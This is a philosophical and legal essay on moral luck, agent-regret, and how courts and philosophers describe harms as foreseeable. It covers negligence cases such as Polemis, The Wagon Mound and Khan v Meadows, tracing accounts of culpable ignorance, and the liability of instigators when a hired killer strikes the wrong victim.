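In *Shame and Necessity*, Williams (1993) returns to Oedipus and argues that the Greeks understood responsibility better than modern readers suppose. He finds four elements in every society's idea of responsibility: someone causes something, the person did or did not intend it, he was or was not in a normal state of mind, and somebody has to respond to what happened. Societies differ in how they weigh and connect these elements. In the *Iliad*, for example, Agamemnon insults Achilles and later says the gods had taken away his wits.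 He denies that he was to blame but still pays a large compensation, because he was the one who did it.

Williams locates the horror of *Oedipus the King* in the discovery that "he did it". He argues that what people have done has an authority in their lives even when they did not do it intentionally. Williams thinks a modern reader who told Oedipus that the parricide was no part of his action would be right about blame but would not help Oedipus, who still has to live as the man who killed his father.

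This account makes sense of the older Oedipus, who insists that he is innocent but still will not touch Theseus's hand. Hegel's distinction explains why he can reject the charge of parricide, and Williams adds a reason why rejecting it does not give him peace.

The people around the driver also have to work out how to respond to him. *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* argues that we need better ways to respond, without blame, to someone who has done harm through no fault of their own, and it draws on tort law and restorative justice. Assuring the driver that the death had nothing to do with him denies something he knows to be true, but treating him as a killer is unjust. A meeting where he can tell the family what happened and they can tell him what they lost might avoid both mistakes.

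### Two drivers with bad brakes

The lorry driver was careful, but Nagel (1976), in *Moral luck*, a reply to Williams, concentrates on people who are at fault. Suppose two drivers both forget to have their brakes checked, and the brakes fail on both cars. One car rolls to a stop on an empty street, and the other hits a child. We are inclined to judge the second driver more harshly, although the only difference is where a child happened to be.

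The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* explains that moral luck occurs whenever luck makes a moral difference. Most people think luck shouldn't make a moral difference, because it seems unfair to judge people for what they can't control. But Nagel argues that if we applied this principle consistently, there would be almost nothing left to judge. Luck affects the results of what people do, the situations they face and even their characters. Oedipus had more than one of these kinds of bad luck. He was hot-tempered, and unlike most hot-tempered young men, he met his father as a stranger on a narrow road.

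Hegel had noticed the same thing about results. He remarked that a criminal benefits if his act has few bad consequences, and that the fully developed consequences of a crime count as part of it. He did not find this especially puzzling, because he thought anyone who acts accepts the risk.

Many philosophers reply to Nagel that the outcome changes what the drivers owe but not how much they are to blame. Michael Zimmerman distinguishes the scope of responsibility from its degree, and says the unlucky driver is responsible for more things than the lucky one but not more responsible. Susan Wolf (2001), in "The Moral of Moral Luck", agrees that the two are equally at fault, but thinks a good person in the unlucky driver's position would take on the consequences rather than calculate the smallest share he could get away with. He should apologise to the parents and offer what help he can. The lucky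 driver has nobody to apologise to, but he should be thoroughly frightened and get his brakes fixed.

A defender of moral luck could object that the unlucky driver will also feel guiltier than the lucky one, and that a court may send only him to prison. The courts' practice is weak evidence, because courts have reasons unrelated to blame for considering results. A death is easier to prove than a near miss, and few people would want police to prosecute every driver with neglected brakes as if he had killed someone. The guilt is harder to explain away, but it may partly be agent-regret, which the driver would have felt even if his brakes had been in good order, and which he can hardly separate from remorse about neglecting them.

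The distinction between blame and what is owed also applies to Oedipus. The oracle said that Thebes would suffer until it got rid of Laius's killer, so he could do the city some good by leaving, whereas putting out his eyes helped nobody. He also owed his daughters help because he was their brother as well as their father. He expects that no man will marry the children of such a union, so before he goes he begs Creon to look after them. A description of what he had done that he did not know at the time, and could not be blamed under, therefore still affected what he had to do once he learned it.

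### Experiments on blame and luck

Nagel's puzzle depends partly on how people judge the unlucky. In *Crime and Punishment*, the psychologist Fiery Cushman (2008) separated what a person wanted, believed and caused. Participants' judgments of whether an act was wrong depended mainly on what the person had wanted and believed, but their judgments of how much blame or punishment the person deserved also depended on whether he had caused harm.

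In one of his stories, a runner sprinkles poppy seeds on a rival's food, thinking the rival is allergic to them, but the rival is actually allergic to hazelnuts. Strangely, people blame the runner less if the rival dies from hazelnuts that were already in the dish than if nobody dies. They seem to look for whoever caused the death and pay less attention to the runner's attempt.

Cushman and colleagues (2009) also tested how people respond when their own money is at stake. One player divided $10 with another by choosing one of three dice and rolling it. One die usually gave a selfish split, one a fair split and one a generous split, but each could produce any of the three. The second player saw which die the first had chosen and how it landed, and could then add to the first player's money or take some away. The response depended partly on the choice of die, but considerably more on the result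 of the roll. Some players therefore lost money after a kind choice and an unlucky roll.

Part of the effect may come from what people think about the unlucky person's beliefs. Liane Young, Shaun Nichols and Rebecca Saxe (2010) described a father who leaves his small son beside a filling bath, believing that the boy will stay where he is. People blame him more if the boy climbs in and drowns, but then his belief is also false. The researchers added a version in which the boy climbs in and comes to no harm, and found that blame depended more on the false belief than on the drowning. People took the belief's falsehood as a sign that the father had lacked good reason for it. This is a poor inference, because a well-founded belief can be false. Oedipus, for example, may have had good reason to believe that Polybus was his father.

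In *No Luck for Moral Luck*, Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery (2019) asked people to judge a lucky and an unlucky person. When the same people judged both side by side, the vast majority found the two equally blameworthy and their actions equally wrong. Their views on punishment depended more on the outcome. When separate groups each read about only one of the two, the outcome affected every kind of judgement. People who read about the bad outcome thought it had been more likely all along, and so judged the person more negligent.

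Kneer and Izabela Skoczeń (2023) examined this explanation in ten experiments with 2,043 participants. Harmful outcomes again made the harm seem more probable in hindsight, and this raised people's ratings of negligence and blame. Only some of the methods they tried reduced the bias. Their results matter for juries, who have no harmless version of the case to compare with what happened.

These findings weaken Nagel's starting point. If people stop blaming the unlucky driver more once they compare him with the lucky one, their first reaction looks more like a mistake about risk than a conviction that luck matters morally. But a majority can be wrong about blame, so the experiments can't show that luck makes no difference to how much blame someone deserves. They also bear little on the lorry driver, since most of the stories involve someone who took a chance or meant harm.

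H. Clark Barrett and colleagues (2016) presented stories about theft, violence and other offences to people in eight small-scale societies and two Western ones. People in all of them gave some weight to intentions and excuses, but the amount varied greatly. This fits Hegel's claim that the right of knowledge is not equally important in all societies, but it does not show that the societies that care most about it are more advanced.

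Rajen Anderson, Rachana Kamtekar and colleagues (2021) came closest to testing agent-regret. They asked people about someone who accidentally harms another person, for instance by spilling coffee. People thought better of those who felt guilty than of those who did not, blamed them less for the accident, and were more willing to trust them in a game with money. Extreme guilt about an accident the person had not caused did not have these effects. Many people therefore seem to share Williams's doubts about a driver who is too easily comforted. They may take guilt as evidence of how much someone cares about others, which would explain why they want him to feel it even when they don't think he did anything wrong.

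## Two burning ships: foreseeable under which description?

Whether someone should have foreseen an outcome can depend on how the outcome is described. At the crossroads, Oedipus could expect that his blow might kill an old man, but hardly that it would kill the king of Thebes. Anyone who claims that he should have foreseen what he did therefore has to say under which description.

Lawyers know how to make an accident sound foreseeable by describing it in general terms. The American torts scholar Clarence Morris drew attention to a Texas case of 1922, *Hines v Morrow*, in which a railway had neglected a muddy hole where its tracks crossed a road. A man with a wooden leg was helping to tow a car out of the hole when his wooden leg stuck in the mud, and a loop of the tow rope caught his good leg and broke it. Nobody would have predicted that. But his lawyer told the court only that his client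 had been using the road lawfully, had slipped into a hole the railway had carelessly left there, and had hurt himself trying to get out. Described that way, the accident sounds like something a railway should expect, and the client won.

### A plank in the hold and oil in the harbour

In the Court of Appeal's *In re Polemis & Furness, Withy & Co* (1921), stevedores were using a sling to move cases of benzine, a kind of petrol, between the holds of the *Thrasyvoulos*. They carelessly let the sling or its rope knock a plank into the hold. Flames rushed up and destroyed the ship. Its owners claimed almost £200,000 from the company that had chartered it, which had to answer for the stevedores' carelessness. The arbitrators found that the plank had struck a spark and that the spark had lit petrol vapour. They also made a finding about what a careful person would have expected, which we can separate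 into two claims:

A reasonable person would have foreseen that a falling plank might damage the ship.

A reasonable person would have foreseen that a falling plank might set the ship on fire.

They accepted the first and rejected the second, although the damage the plank did was to set the ship on fire. "Foresee" works like "believe" in this respect.

The Court of Appeal made the charterers pay. Lord Justice Scrutton said that knocking down the plank was careless because it might easily have hurt a workman or damaged the cargo or the ship. He thought that once an act is careless, it doesn't matter if the harm is not "the exact kind of damage one would expect", so long as it follows directly from the act. One of the charterers' barristers had conceded that a careless person is liable even if the damage is greater than expected, but argued that he isn't liable if it is of another type. Lord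 Justice Bankes refused to draw that distinction. On this rule, judges consider what was foreseeable only to decide whether someone was careless. After that they don't have to choose a description of the harm, and someone who clumsily knocks down a plank can be liable for the loss of a ship.

Forty years later, judges in London decided that this was too harsh. In 1951, the crew of the *Wagon Mound* had carelessly spilt furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf owned by Morts Dock, who were repairing another ship there. Their manager stopped the welding, made enquiries and decided that it was safe to go on. Two days later, molten metal apparently fell on cotton waste floating in the oil, and the fire badly damaged the wharf and the ship.

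The trial judge found that the *Wagon Mound*'s charterers could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn when spread on water. Morts Dock had not expected it to burn either, and its lawyers insisted at the trial that it must have been petrol because it had caught fire. But the oil had also congealed on the slipways and interfered with work there. This damage was slight and nobody claimed money for it, but it was foreseeable, and under the rule in *Polemis* that made the charterers liable for the fire as well. One of the Australian judges remarked that in the events leading to the fire "improbability was heaped upon improbability", but they followed the rule, unhappily.

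The Privy Council decided the appeal in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961), known as *The Wagon Mound*. Viscount Simonds, giving the judgment, said that *Polemis* was no longer good law. Liability depended on whether the damage was "of such a kind as the reasonable man should have foreseen", so the claim in negligence failed. To support this rule, he imagined a careless B who causes the same unforeseeable damage to A and to C, and also causes A some trivial damage that B should have foreseen. Under the old rule, B would have to pay for A's unforeseeable damage but not for C's, which Simonds thought would be hard to defend.

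This is a strong argument against *Polemis*, but it leaves a gap in the rule that replaced that case. The fouling and the fire were both damage to the wharf by spilt oil. Simonds assumed that fire was a separate kind of damage without saying how to tell one kind from another. He quoted an earlier judge's remark that the test of liability for shock is whether injury by shock was foreseeable, and replaced "shock" with "fire".

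The owners of the burned ships later sued separately over the same fire, and in 1966 they won. The evidence was different, and this time the Privy Council held that a competent ship's engineer would have seen a small but real risk of fire. Morts Dock had reason not to argue this in its own case, because its welders should then also have known that the oil might burn, and their carelessness would have defeated its claim.

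### A lamp and a lid

Two accidents litigated in 1963 show how much depends on what counts as a kind. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), decided by the House of Lords, Post Office workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended while they went for tea. It was covered by a tent and surrounded by burning paraffin lamps. Two boys, aged eight and ten, took a lamp into the tent and explored the hole. After they climbed out, the younger one tripped over the lamp and knocked it in. Paraffin escaped, vaporised and exploded, with flames thirty feet high, and the boy fell into the hole and was severely burned. The experts thought this explanation of the explosion unlikely, but nobody had a better one.

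Most of the Scottish judges had asked whether the explosion was foreseeable. It was not, so the boy's claim failed. The House of Lords unanimously asked whether the burns were foreseeable. Lord Reid said that a careless person escapes liability only if the harm differs in kind from what was foreseeable, and a boy who plays with a paraffin lamp may obviously burn himself. Lord Pearce called the accident "but a variant of the foreseeable". Lord Jenkins imagined two boys who each upset a lamp over themselves. One sets his clothes alight, and the other's lamp explodes in his face. Lord Jenkins did not think it right that only the first should have a remedy.

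Nine months later, Lord Pearce was one of the three Court of Appeal judges who decided *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963). A factory had a bath of molten cyanide at 800 degrees Centigrade, with a loose cover made of asbestos and cement. Somebody knocked the cover into the liquid. Nobody was alarmed, and two men went closer to see where it had gone. A minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned several people, including Doughty. Later experiments showed that the cover material gives off water at such temperatures, which turns to steam and throws the liquid out. Factories in Britain and America had used these covers for more than twenty years without anyone suspecting that this could happen.

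Doughty's barrister relied on the case of the boy in the manhole. The barrister argued that a heavy object falling into the bath might splash someone, so burns from escaping liquid were foreseeable, and Doughty had suffered such burns. On this view, the eruption was only a more dramatic splash. The Court of Appeal rejected the argument, and Lord Pearce now thought it "quite unrealistic" to call the accident a variant of the perils of splashing.

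In all four cases the harm was foreseeable under one description and unforeseeable under another:

| Where it happened | Foreseeable as | Unforeseeable as | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ship's hold | Damage to the ship | Fire from a spark | The charterers paid |
| The harbour (1961) | Damage from spilt oil | Damage by fire | The negligence claim failed |
| The manhole | Burns from a lamp | An explosion of paraffin vapour | The boy won |
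| The cauldron | Burns from escaping liquid | An eruption caused by a chemical change | The workman lost |

The judges described the manhole accident broadly and the cauldron accident narrowly. Had they done the reverse, the boy would have lost and Doughty would have won. There is still some reason to treat the cases differently. Lord Justice Diplock pointed out that the cover presented two risks. Dropped hard, it might splash people within about a foot of the bath, as any object of its size and weight might. Once under the surface, it would cause an eruption, which nobody knew at the time. The factory had to guard against the splash, but the splash never touched Doughty. The men would not have been careless if they had lowered the cover in on purpose, so Diplock could not see how knocking it in by accident made them careless. But in Edinburgh, leaving the manhole unguarded was careless towards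 the very boy who was hurt.

### Looking for the right description

Asking whether the harm was of the same *kind* as the foreseeable harm stops a defendant from escaping liability because the burns were worse than anyone expected. But it doesn't settle which description to use, because there is no official list of kinds of harm. If we describe the harm as broadly as "injury", nearly every accident becomes foreseeable and we return to the rule in *Polemis*. If we describe it in enough detail, no accident is foreseeable, because no two happen in quite the same way. In the manhole case, Lord Pearce warned that demanding too much precision would be unfair to the injured person.

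A better answer starts from why the act was careless. Nolan and Plunkett, in *Keeping Negligence Simple*, argue that people are generally liable only for harm that comes from the risks that made their conduct negligent. They use Lord Hoffmann's example of a mountaineer who asks a doctor about his knee. The doctor examines it carelessly and passes it as fit. The mountaineer goes on an expedition he would otherwise have missed, and is hurt in a way that has nothing to do with his knee. An avalanche, for example, is a foreseeable danger of mountaineering, but the risk of one is not what made the examination careless. This principle includes the test for kinds of harm, because a harm nobody could foresee can't be a reason for taking care.

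Duff gives a similar reason for preferring some descriptions to others, though he is writing about side effects that people do foresee. If I cross a snowy lawn knowing that I will leave footprints, it would be senseless to ask me to justify marking the snow unless there was some reason not to mark it. In Duff's view, to hold someone responsible for an effect is to ask them to explain or justify their action "as thus described", so the description has to be one that gave them a reason against acting. Hegel's arsonist has to answer for the spread of his fire for much the same reason, since the danger of its spreading is a main reason not to start one.

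This narrows the choice of description but does not remove it, because risks need describing too. In *Jolley v Sutton London Borough Council* (2000), a council had left a rotten boat on a housing estate. Two teenage boys jacked it up to repair it, and it fell on one of them and broke his back. The council admitted that it should have removed the boat, because a child might climb on it and fall through the planks. The Court of Appeal thought this accident was of a different type. The House of Lords disagreed and described the risk as that of children meddling with the boat and getting hurt. Lord Hoffmann said that what must be foreseeable is injury of a certain description, and that the description comes from the risk. But the two courts also disagreed about how to describe the risk.

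It may help to ask what precaution the risk called for, and whether it would also have prevented the harm that occurred. A watchman at the manhole would have protected the boy from both ordinary burns and the explosion. Taking care not to drop the cover hard enough to splash anyone would not have stopped it from sliding quietly under the surface. This test does not work for the *Thrasyvoulos*, because keeping hold of the plank would have prevented the fire as well as protecting the workmen's heads, yet preventing a fire was not among the reasons for keeping hold of it.

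### The doctor who advised about haemophilia

Sometimes the people involved have agreed in advance what the danger is. In 2006 Ms Meadows learned that her baby nephew had haemophilia, a hereditary disease in which the blood does not clot properly. She wanted to avoid having a child with the disease, so she asked at her doctors' surgery whether she carried the gene. The doctors arranged the wrong tests, which could show only whether she had the disease herself. Dr Khan told her the results were normal and led her to believe her children would be safe. In fact she was a carrier, and she later had a son with severe haemophilia. When he was a small boy, doctors found that he was also autistic. The autism was unrelated to the haemophilia. If Dr Khan had sent her for the right test, Ms Meadows would have had the foetus tested and ended the pregnancy.

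Dr Khan accepted that she must pay the extra costs of the haemophilia, which the two sides put at £1.4 million. The autism would add £7.6 million. She could not argue that the autism was unforeseeable, because both sides agreed that a child with such a condition was a foreseeable result of her mistake, as it is of any pregnancy. The trial judge awarded the full £9 million. In *Khan v Meadows* (2021), seven judges of the UK Supreme Court unanimously limited the award to £1.4 million.

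The judges relied on the purpose of the consultation. Ms Meadows had asked about one risk, and Dr Khan had undertaken to advise only on that. As a check, they asked what would have happened if the advice had been true. Ms Meadows would not have carried the gene, and her son would have been born with autism but without haemophilia. So the autism did not result from what was wrong with the advice. Lord Burrows added that if she could recover these costs, it was hard to see why she could not also recover them for a child with autism but no haemophilia, even though the risk she had asked about would not have materialised.

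Read de re, it is true that good advice would have let Ms Meadows avoid the pregnancy that led to a child with autism. But her purpose was to avoid haemophilia, so avoiding the autism would have been a mere consequence of the advice. The UK Supreme Court distinguished her case from those of two earlier mothers who had wanted no more children at all. Their doctors had undertaken to prevent any birth, or to make sure that the mother was not pregnant, and had to pay for any disability the child had.

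Purpose fixes the description better than the other tests do, because patient and doctor had settled on "haemophilia" before anything went wrong. But someone still has to interpret what they settled on. If Ms Meadows had asked more generally whether it was wise for her to have a baby, the damages for the same mistake about the same gene might have been several times higher. Lord Leggatt noted that a patient's question does not always limit a doctor's duty, since a doctor may have to mention a serious risk that the patient never asked about. The two conditions are also hard to separate in practice. Because of his autism, the boy does not tell his parents when he is bleeding, and he is unlikely to learn to manage his own treatment. Both conditions therefore contribute to the extra supervision he needs. Under the judges' test, that supervision seems to belong with the haemophilia, since without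 that disease there would be no bleeds to watch for, but the parties had agreed their figures, so no judge had to decide.

The method also needs a relationship between the people involved. An adviser, unlike someone who gives an order, leaves the other person to decide what to do, so it makes sense to ask which part of the decision the adviser took responsibility for. The workmen in Edinburgh had not undertaken to do anything for the boy. Lord Leggatt declined to extend the reasoning to careless drivers, and Nolan and Plunkett think it would only complicate such cases.

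### Blame for what one did not know

Courts compare a careless person with a reasonable one, even if the danger never crossed the careless person's mind. Many philosophers find this hard to accept as an account of blame. If someone has no idea that she is doing harm, it seems unfair to blame her for not stopping.

One reply is that we can blame her if her ignorance was her own fault. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), Holly Smith describes a doctor who damages a premature baby's eyes by giving it too much oxygen. He doesn't know the danger because he didn't read the journal that had reported it. Smith calls his failure to read it a "benighting act", one that leaves a person ignorant later. Philosophers call this way of explaining blame *tracing*. The usual example is a drunk driver who may be unable to control the car when he hits someone, but who was sober when he started drinking and knew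 he would be driving home.

Applied strictly, tracing may not stop at the skipped journal. If the doctor skipped it because he sincerely thought it unimportant, he was acting from ignorance then too, and we have to look for a still earlier fault. Gideon Rosen (2004), in *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility*, argues that the search can stop only where someone did something he knew was wrong. Since we can seldom be sure that this happened, Rosen concludes that we can seldom be confident that anyone deserves blame.

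Manuel Vargas (2005), in *The Trouble with Tracing*, objects that there is often no suitable earlier moment to trace blame back to, even where blame seems plainly right. His best-known character is Jeff, a middle manager who lays off some employees rudely and callously, and is now too insensitive to notice. He deliberately became like this at fifteen, after seeing that the obnoxious boys had more success with girls. But no fifteen-year-old could be expected to foresee that imitating them would lead him, decades later, to mistreat people he was laying off. So either Jeff is not to blame for how he treats them, or tracing does not explain why he is.

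In *The Truth about Tracing* (2009), John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini reply that Vargas has described the outcome too precisely. They think it is enough that the boy could have foreseen that if he became a jerk, he would treat some people badly at some time, even though he could not have foreseen that he would fire those people from that company on that day, or even that he would ever fire anybody.

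This repeats the dispute about the lamp and the lid, and Fischer and Tognazzini's answer has the same weakness as the law's talk of kinds. It is plausible for Jeff, because being unkind to people is what was wrong with becoming a jerk. But a coarse enough description would make almost anything traceable. A boy who gives up science at school could foresee that he will one day be ignorant of something important, yet it would be absurd to blame him forty years later for not knowing what asbestos cement does in molten cyanide. They need a way to say which coarse descriptions count, and the best candidate seems to be the reason the earlier choice was wrong.

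### The dog in the van

George Sher (2009), in *Who Knew?*, denies that we always need an earlier fault. He describes a mother, Alessandra, who drives to school on a hot day to collect her children. She leaves the family's dog in the back of the van because collecting them never takes long. At the school she spends hours sorting out a muddle about misbehaviour and unfair punishment, and she forgets the dog. When she gets back, it is unconscious from the heat.

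Most people think Alessandra is to blame. A defender of tracing can say that she should not have left the dog on such a day, since anyone can be delayed. But her worst failure seems to be forgetting the dog for hours, and she never decided to do that. Sher holds that she is responsible because she had all the information she needed, and because her failure to think of the dog fell below a standard that applied to her and came from the attitudes and dispositions that make her who she is. He rejects what he calls the "searchlight view", on which people are responsible only for what they are consciously aware of.

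The last part of his account is the hardest to accept. Perhaps Alessandra forgot the dog because she is devoted to her children and was furious on their behalf. It is odd to treat something admirable in her as the reason she is to blame. Other philosophers who share Sher's conclusion, including Randolph Clarke in *Omissions* (2014), put more weight on what the person was capable of. Alessandra has an ordinary memory, has remembered the dog on other days, and was not impaired by illness or drugs, so it was fair to expect her to remember.

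Those who favour tracing can object that this sort of capacity is not under her control. While she was arguing with the head teacher, she could not have decided to remember the dog, because she would already have had to be thinking of it. That is true, but we expect people to remember things without supposing that they decide to. A friend who forgets to meet someone at the station still owes an apology. Sher and Clarke seem right at least that Alessandra is answerable for what happened to the dog. How much blame she deserves is less clear, though it is surely less than someone who thought of the dog and could not be bothered to go back would deserve.

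Being able to notice means being able to notice something in particular. The workmen in Edinburgh could have realised that children might burn themselves on the lamps, but not that paraffin vapour might explode in the manhole. The man who knocked the cover into the cyanide could have noticed that his elbow was too close to it. No one in the factory, including the two people watching the cyanide, could have noticed that it would erupt, however hard they looked.

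## The hired killer and the wrong victim: answering for how an order is carried out

Nobody in the manhole or cyanide bath cases wanted to hurt anyone. Foreseeability raises a different problem when one person orders a killing and another kills the wrong man.

In 1858 Rosahl, a timber merchant near Halle in Prussia, offered his workman Rose a large reward to shoot a carpenter called Schliebe, to whom Rosahl owed money. Rose knew Schliebe well. He hid beside a road that Schliebe had to take and killed a man he mistook for Schliebe in the dusk. According to the law student Adler17, in *Historical Criminal Cases*, the victim was Ernst Harnisch, a seventeen-year-old schoolboy. A jury convicted both Rose and Rosahl. Prussia's highest court upheld the verdicts in 1859, reasoning that because the mistake did not affect Rose's guilt, it could not affect Rosahl's either.

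### The wrong man and the bad shot

Rose hit the man he aimed at but was wrong about who that man was. Suppose instead that he had recognised Schliebe, fired at him, missed, and killed Harnisch, who was walking a few steps behind. German lawyers call Rose's actual mistake *error in persona* (a mistake about the person) and the imagined miss *aberratio ictus* (a blow that goes astray).

"Rose intended to kill Harnisch" has a true reading and a false one, as "Oedipus intended to strike his father" does:

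∃x (x is Harnisch and Rose intends that he kills x)

Rose intends that ∃x (x is Harnisch and he kills x)

The first sentence is true, because Rose meant to kill the figure on the road, and that figure was Harnisch. This is enough for murder, since the law protects schoolboys and carpenters alike. Germany's Federal Court of Justice, in BGH (2024), explains that the legal definition of an offence concerns the kind of thing the offender attacks and not its identity, so confusing two targets of the same legal kind is no defence. If Rose had taken Harnisch for a deer, as Nicole took the cow, he would not have meant to kill a person. If he had shot at Schliebe, missed, and hit Harnisch, neither sentence about Harnisch would be true.

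Rosahl's order is harder to describe. He would never have accepted that he ordered Rose to kill Harnisch, so the de dicto report is false. The de re report seems false too, because Harnisch did not fit the name "Schliebe". The wine cellar case is different because the nephew opened the one bottle that fitted his aunt's words. From Rosahl's point of view, Rose's mistake was rather like a shot that missed its target.

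According to Kindhäuser's lecture notes on criminal law, *Skript zur Vorlesung Strafrecht AT*, a minority of German scholars take this view. They hold that Rosahl is guilty of attempting to instigate the murder of Schliebe, and perhaps also of negligently causing Harnisch's death. The minority is sizeable, and a worksheet from Universität Tübingen (2025) lists more than a dozen supporters, including the influential criminal lawyer Claus Roxin.

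But a hired killer, unlike a bullet, has to recognise the victim. Anyone who hires him leaves that to him, knowing that people misjudge what they see, particularly in the dark. This is the best argument for the majority, who hold Rosahl guilty of instigating the murder that Rose committed.

### Binding's objection

The German jurist Karl Binding thought the majority view led to an absurd result. Suppose Rose bends over the body, sees that he has killed the wrong man and goes back to his hiding place. He shoots the next man to come along, who isn't Schliebe either, and carries on until he kills Schliebe. If Rose's mistakes make no difference to Rosahl's guilt, Rosahl has instigated every one of these murders, though he wanted only one man dead.

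Holding Rosahl responsible for only one killing, because he ordered only one, doesn't solve the problem. If the first killing fulfils the order and Rose alone is responsible for any further deaths, then Rosahl is guilty of instigating the murder of Harnisch, whom he never mentioned, but not that of Schliebe, the only person he asked Rose to kill. If we count Schliebe's death against him instead, then whether he instigated Harnisch's murder depends on whether Rose went on to kill Schliebe, which is no more plausible.

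A bolder reply is that Rosahl must answer for all the deaths. Rose goes back to his hiding place because the job isn't done, and it isn't done because the order was to kill Schliebe. If Rosahl wanted to limit the deaths, he should not have sent an armed man to wait for someone in the dark. This reply seems acceptable if it means only that Rosahl is answerable for the deaths, but it does not show that he *ordered* them, and German law punishes an instigator for a crime he got someone else to commit, within the same range as the killer. Binding's objection therefore succeeds against the claim that Rosahl ordered the boy's death, but it is much weaker against the claim that he has to answer for it.

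### The farmer's son and the wrong garage

The Federal Court of Justice considered a similar killing in 1990, in what German lawyers call the farm-heir case. A farmer had fallen out with his son over the farm and hired a man to kill him. The man waited in a dark stable that the son was expected to enter. A neighbour built like the son came in instead, carrying a bag as the son usually did, and the hired man shot him.

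The court held the father guilty of instigating murder. The Prussian judges had simply said that what is irrelevant to the killer is irrelevant to the instigator. Under the BGH's version of the rule, the killer's mistake makes no difference to the instigator if the departure from the plan is within what general experience would lead one to foresee, and so does not call for a different judgement of the deed. Shooting a neighbour who walks into a farmer's stable in the evening falls well within that limit, but shooting a stranger in another town because of a vague resemblance might not.

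This limit does not settle Binding's imagined evening, because a second mistake in the same bad light may be just as foreseeable as the first. It also faces the same difficulty as the case of the two burning ships, since the shooting was foreseeable when described as "shooting the wrong person" but hardly so when described as "shooting the neighbour with the bag".

Kindhäuser describes a third position, which makes the result depend on the instructions. If the killer follows the instigator's directions and they lead him to the wrong person, the mistake is also the instigator's. The same is true if the instigator gave only general directions, or none, and the killer acted on the information he had, because the instigator then created the added risk of a mix-up. But if the killer departs from his directions, for instance by confusing the address he was given, the instigator is treated like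 someone whose shot went astray.

This seems the most promising of the three, and Crawford's distinction between the feature of a thing that motivates a person and the feature he uses to find it helps show why. The farmer's motive concerned his heir, but the hired man needed a way to recognise him, such as the place, the hour and the man's build. The neighbour fitted the part of the order meant for finding the victim, though not the part that gave the reason for killing him. So it is fair to say that the hired man was carrying out the farmer's instructions when he fired. Rosahl has a slightly better case. Rose had known Schliebe for months and needed no description, so Rosahl could reasonably have expected him to get the right man, though less reasonably after dark.

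In the case decided in 2024, a man suspected an acquaintance of informing on him to the police, and asked someone he had met in prison to burn the garage on the acquaintance's family property. He briefly pointed out the property from a moving car at night, and sent a screenshot of the address with the wrong house number. The arsonists followed Google Maps to a property 500 metres away and set fire to another family's garage. The owner put the fire out.

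The next day the man found the right garage untouched and told them to try again that evening. They went back to the same wrong house, and the owner, by now on his guard, put that fire out too. After receiving a message that the job was done, the man went to look, found nothing burnt, and had his accomplice show him where they had been. The man slapped him, drove him to the right property and told him to burn exactly "this house". The third fire caused 1.6 million euros in damage.

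The BGH upheld the man's conviction for three separate acts of instigation. He had deliberately given up control of events, and the brief drive in the dark and the wrong address were his own doing, so he had to accept the risk of confusion. The case is close to Binding's example, but the crucial difference is that the arsonists thought they had finished after each of the first two fires and went out again only after a new request. Binding's killer needs no new request because he knows he hasn't finished.

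### The poisoned apple

English judges had reached the opposite result for an adviser in the 1570s. John Saunders wanted to be rid of his wife, and Alexander Archer advised him to poison her and got him the poison. Saunders gave it to her in a roasted apple. She ate a little and passed the rest to their three-year-old daughter. Saunders said apples were bad for small children, but when his wife disagreed, he let the child eat it for fear of giving himself away. The mother recovered, but the girl died.

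The judges found Saunders guilty of murdering his daughter. They concluded that Archer was not an accessory, because he had agreed to the poisoning of the wife, not the daughter. They still kept him in prison from one session to the next so that he could obtain a pardon.

The contrast with Rosahl is less sharp than it looks, because Rose killed Harnisch while trying to do what Rosahl had asked, whereas Saunders was not trying to carry out Archer's advice when he watched his daughter eat. He could have taken the apple away, and he alone chose not to. Edmund Plowden, who reported the case, added examples that illustrate the difference. If I tell a man to burn a house that he knows well, and he burns a different one, I am not an accessory to that fire. But if he burns the right house and the flames spread next door, I am an accessory to both fires, because the second followed from what I ordered.

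Plowden's example does not cover a killer who does not know his victim. Michael Foster, an English judge writing in 1762, considered that case. A hires B to murder C, whom B has never met, and describes C's build and clothes and where to find him. B waits at the right place and kills D, who fits the description. Foster thought that A should answer for D's death, because B had only A's description to go by and almost anyone in B's position might have made the same mistake. Under his general test, A answers for an event that was a probable consequence, in the ordinary course of things, of what A had asked for, but not for some other crime that B knowingly chose to commit. This test is very close to the German rule of 1990, and courts long used the idea of probable consequences in cases that did not involve mistaken identity.

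### Does an intention transfer?

Saunders did not mean to poison his daughter when he prepared the apple. Lawyers have often explained his guilt by the doctrine of transferred malice, called *transferred intent* in America, which treats an intention to harm one person as an intention to harm whoever is actually harmed. Husak (1996), in *Transferred Intent*, suggests that the doctrine may have first appeared in his case. It is an awkward first case because Saunders knew by the end that his daughter was eating the apple.

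Husak uses a simpler case. Smith shoots at Black, misses through bad aim and kills White, a bystander in plain view. Courts in England and America convict Smith of murdering White, whereas German courts do not transfer his intention. Husak sets out the argument that makes the doctrine seem necessary. Murder is the intentional killing of a human being, so Smith is a murderer only if he intentionally killed someone. He did not kill Black, and he did not kill White intentionally, so he murdered nobody. The doctrine blocks this conclusion by treating the killing of White as intentional.

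Many lawyers admit that this is a fiction, because nothing passes from Black to White except the bullet. Others, whom Husak calls abolitionists, think that no fiction is needed. On their view the law requires an intention to kill a person, and Smith had one. The disagreement is about which of these a prosecutor must prove, where x is always a person:

∃x (Smith kills x and Smith intends that he kills x)

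∃x (Smith kills x) and Smith intends that ∃x (he kills x)

The first is false, since the only person Smith killed was White. The second is true, and "killing a person with intent to kill a person" can have that meaning. Lawyers may have overlooked this reading, just as Anderson thinks they overlooked one in the case of the dead voter. Shachar Eldar's *Examining Intent through the Lens of Complicity* (2015) presents the same choice as one between intentions tied to a specific object and intentions directed at a type of object.

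Yet Smith differs from the thief with the handbag, who would have been content with anything valuable. Smith wanted to kill Black in particular, and White's death did nothing for him. He has the general intention to kill a person only because Black is a person. Perhaps the law should require only that general intention, since Smith's willingness to take a life is what makes him so bad. But the second formula is also true if he misses everybody, chases Black in his car and accidentally runs over a cyclist on the way. Hardly anyone would call that murder just because he planned to kill Black.

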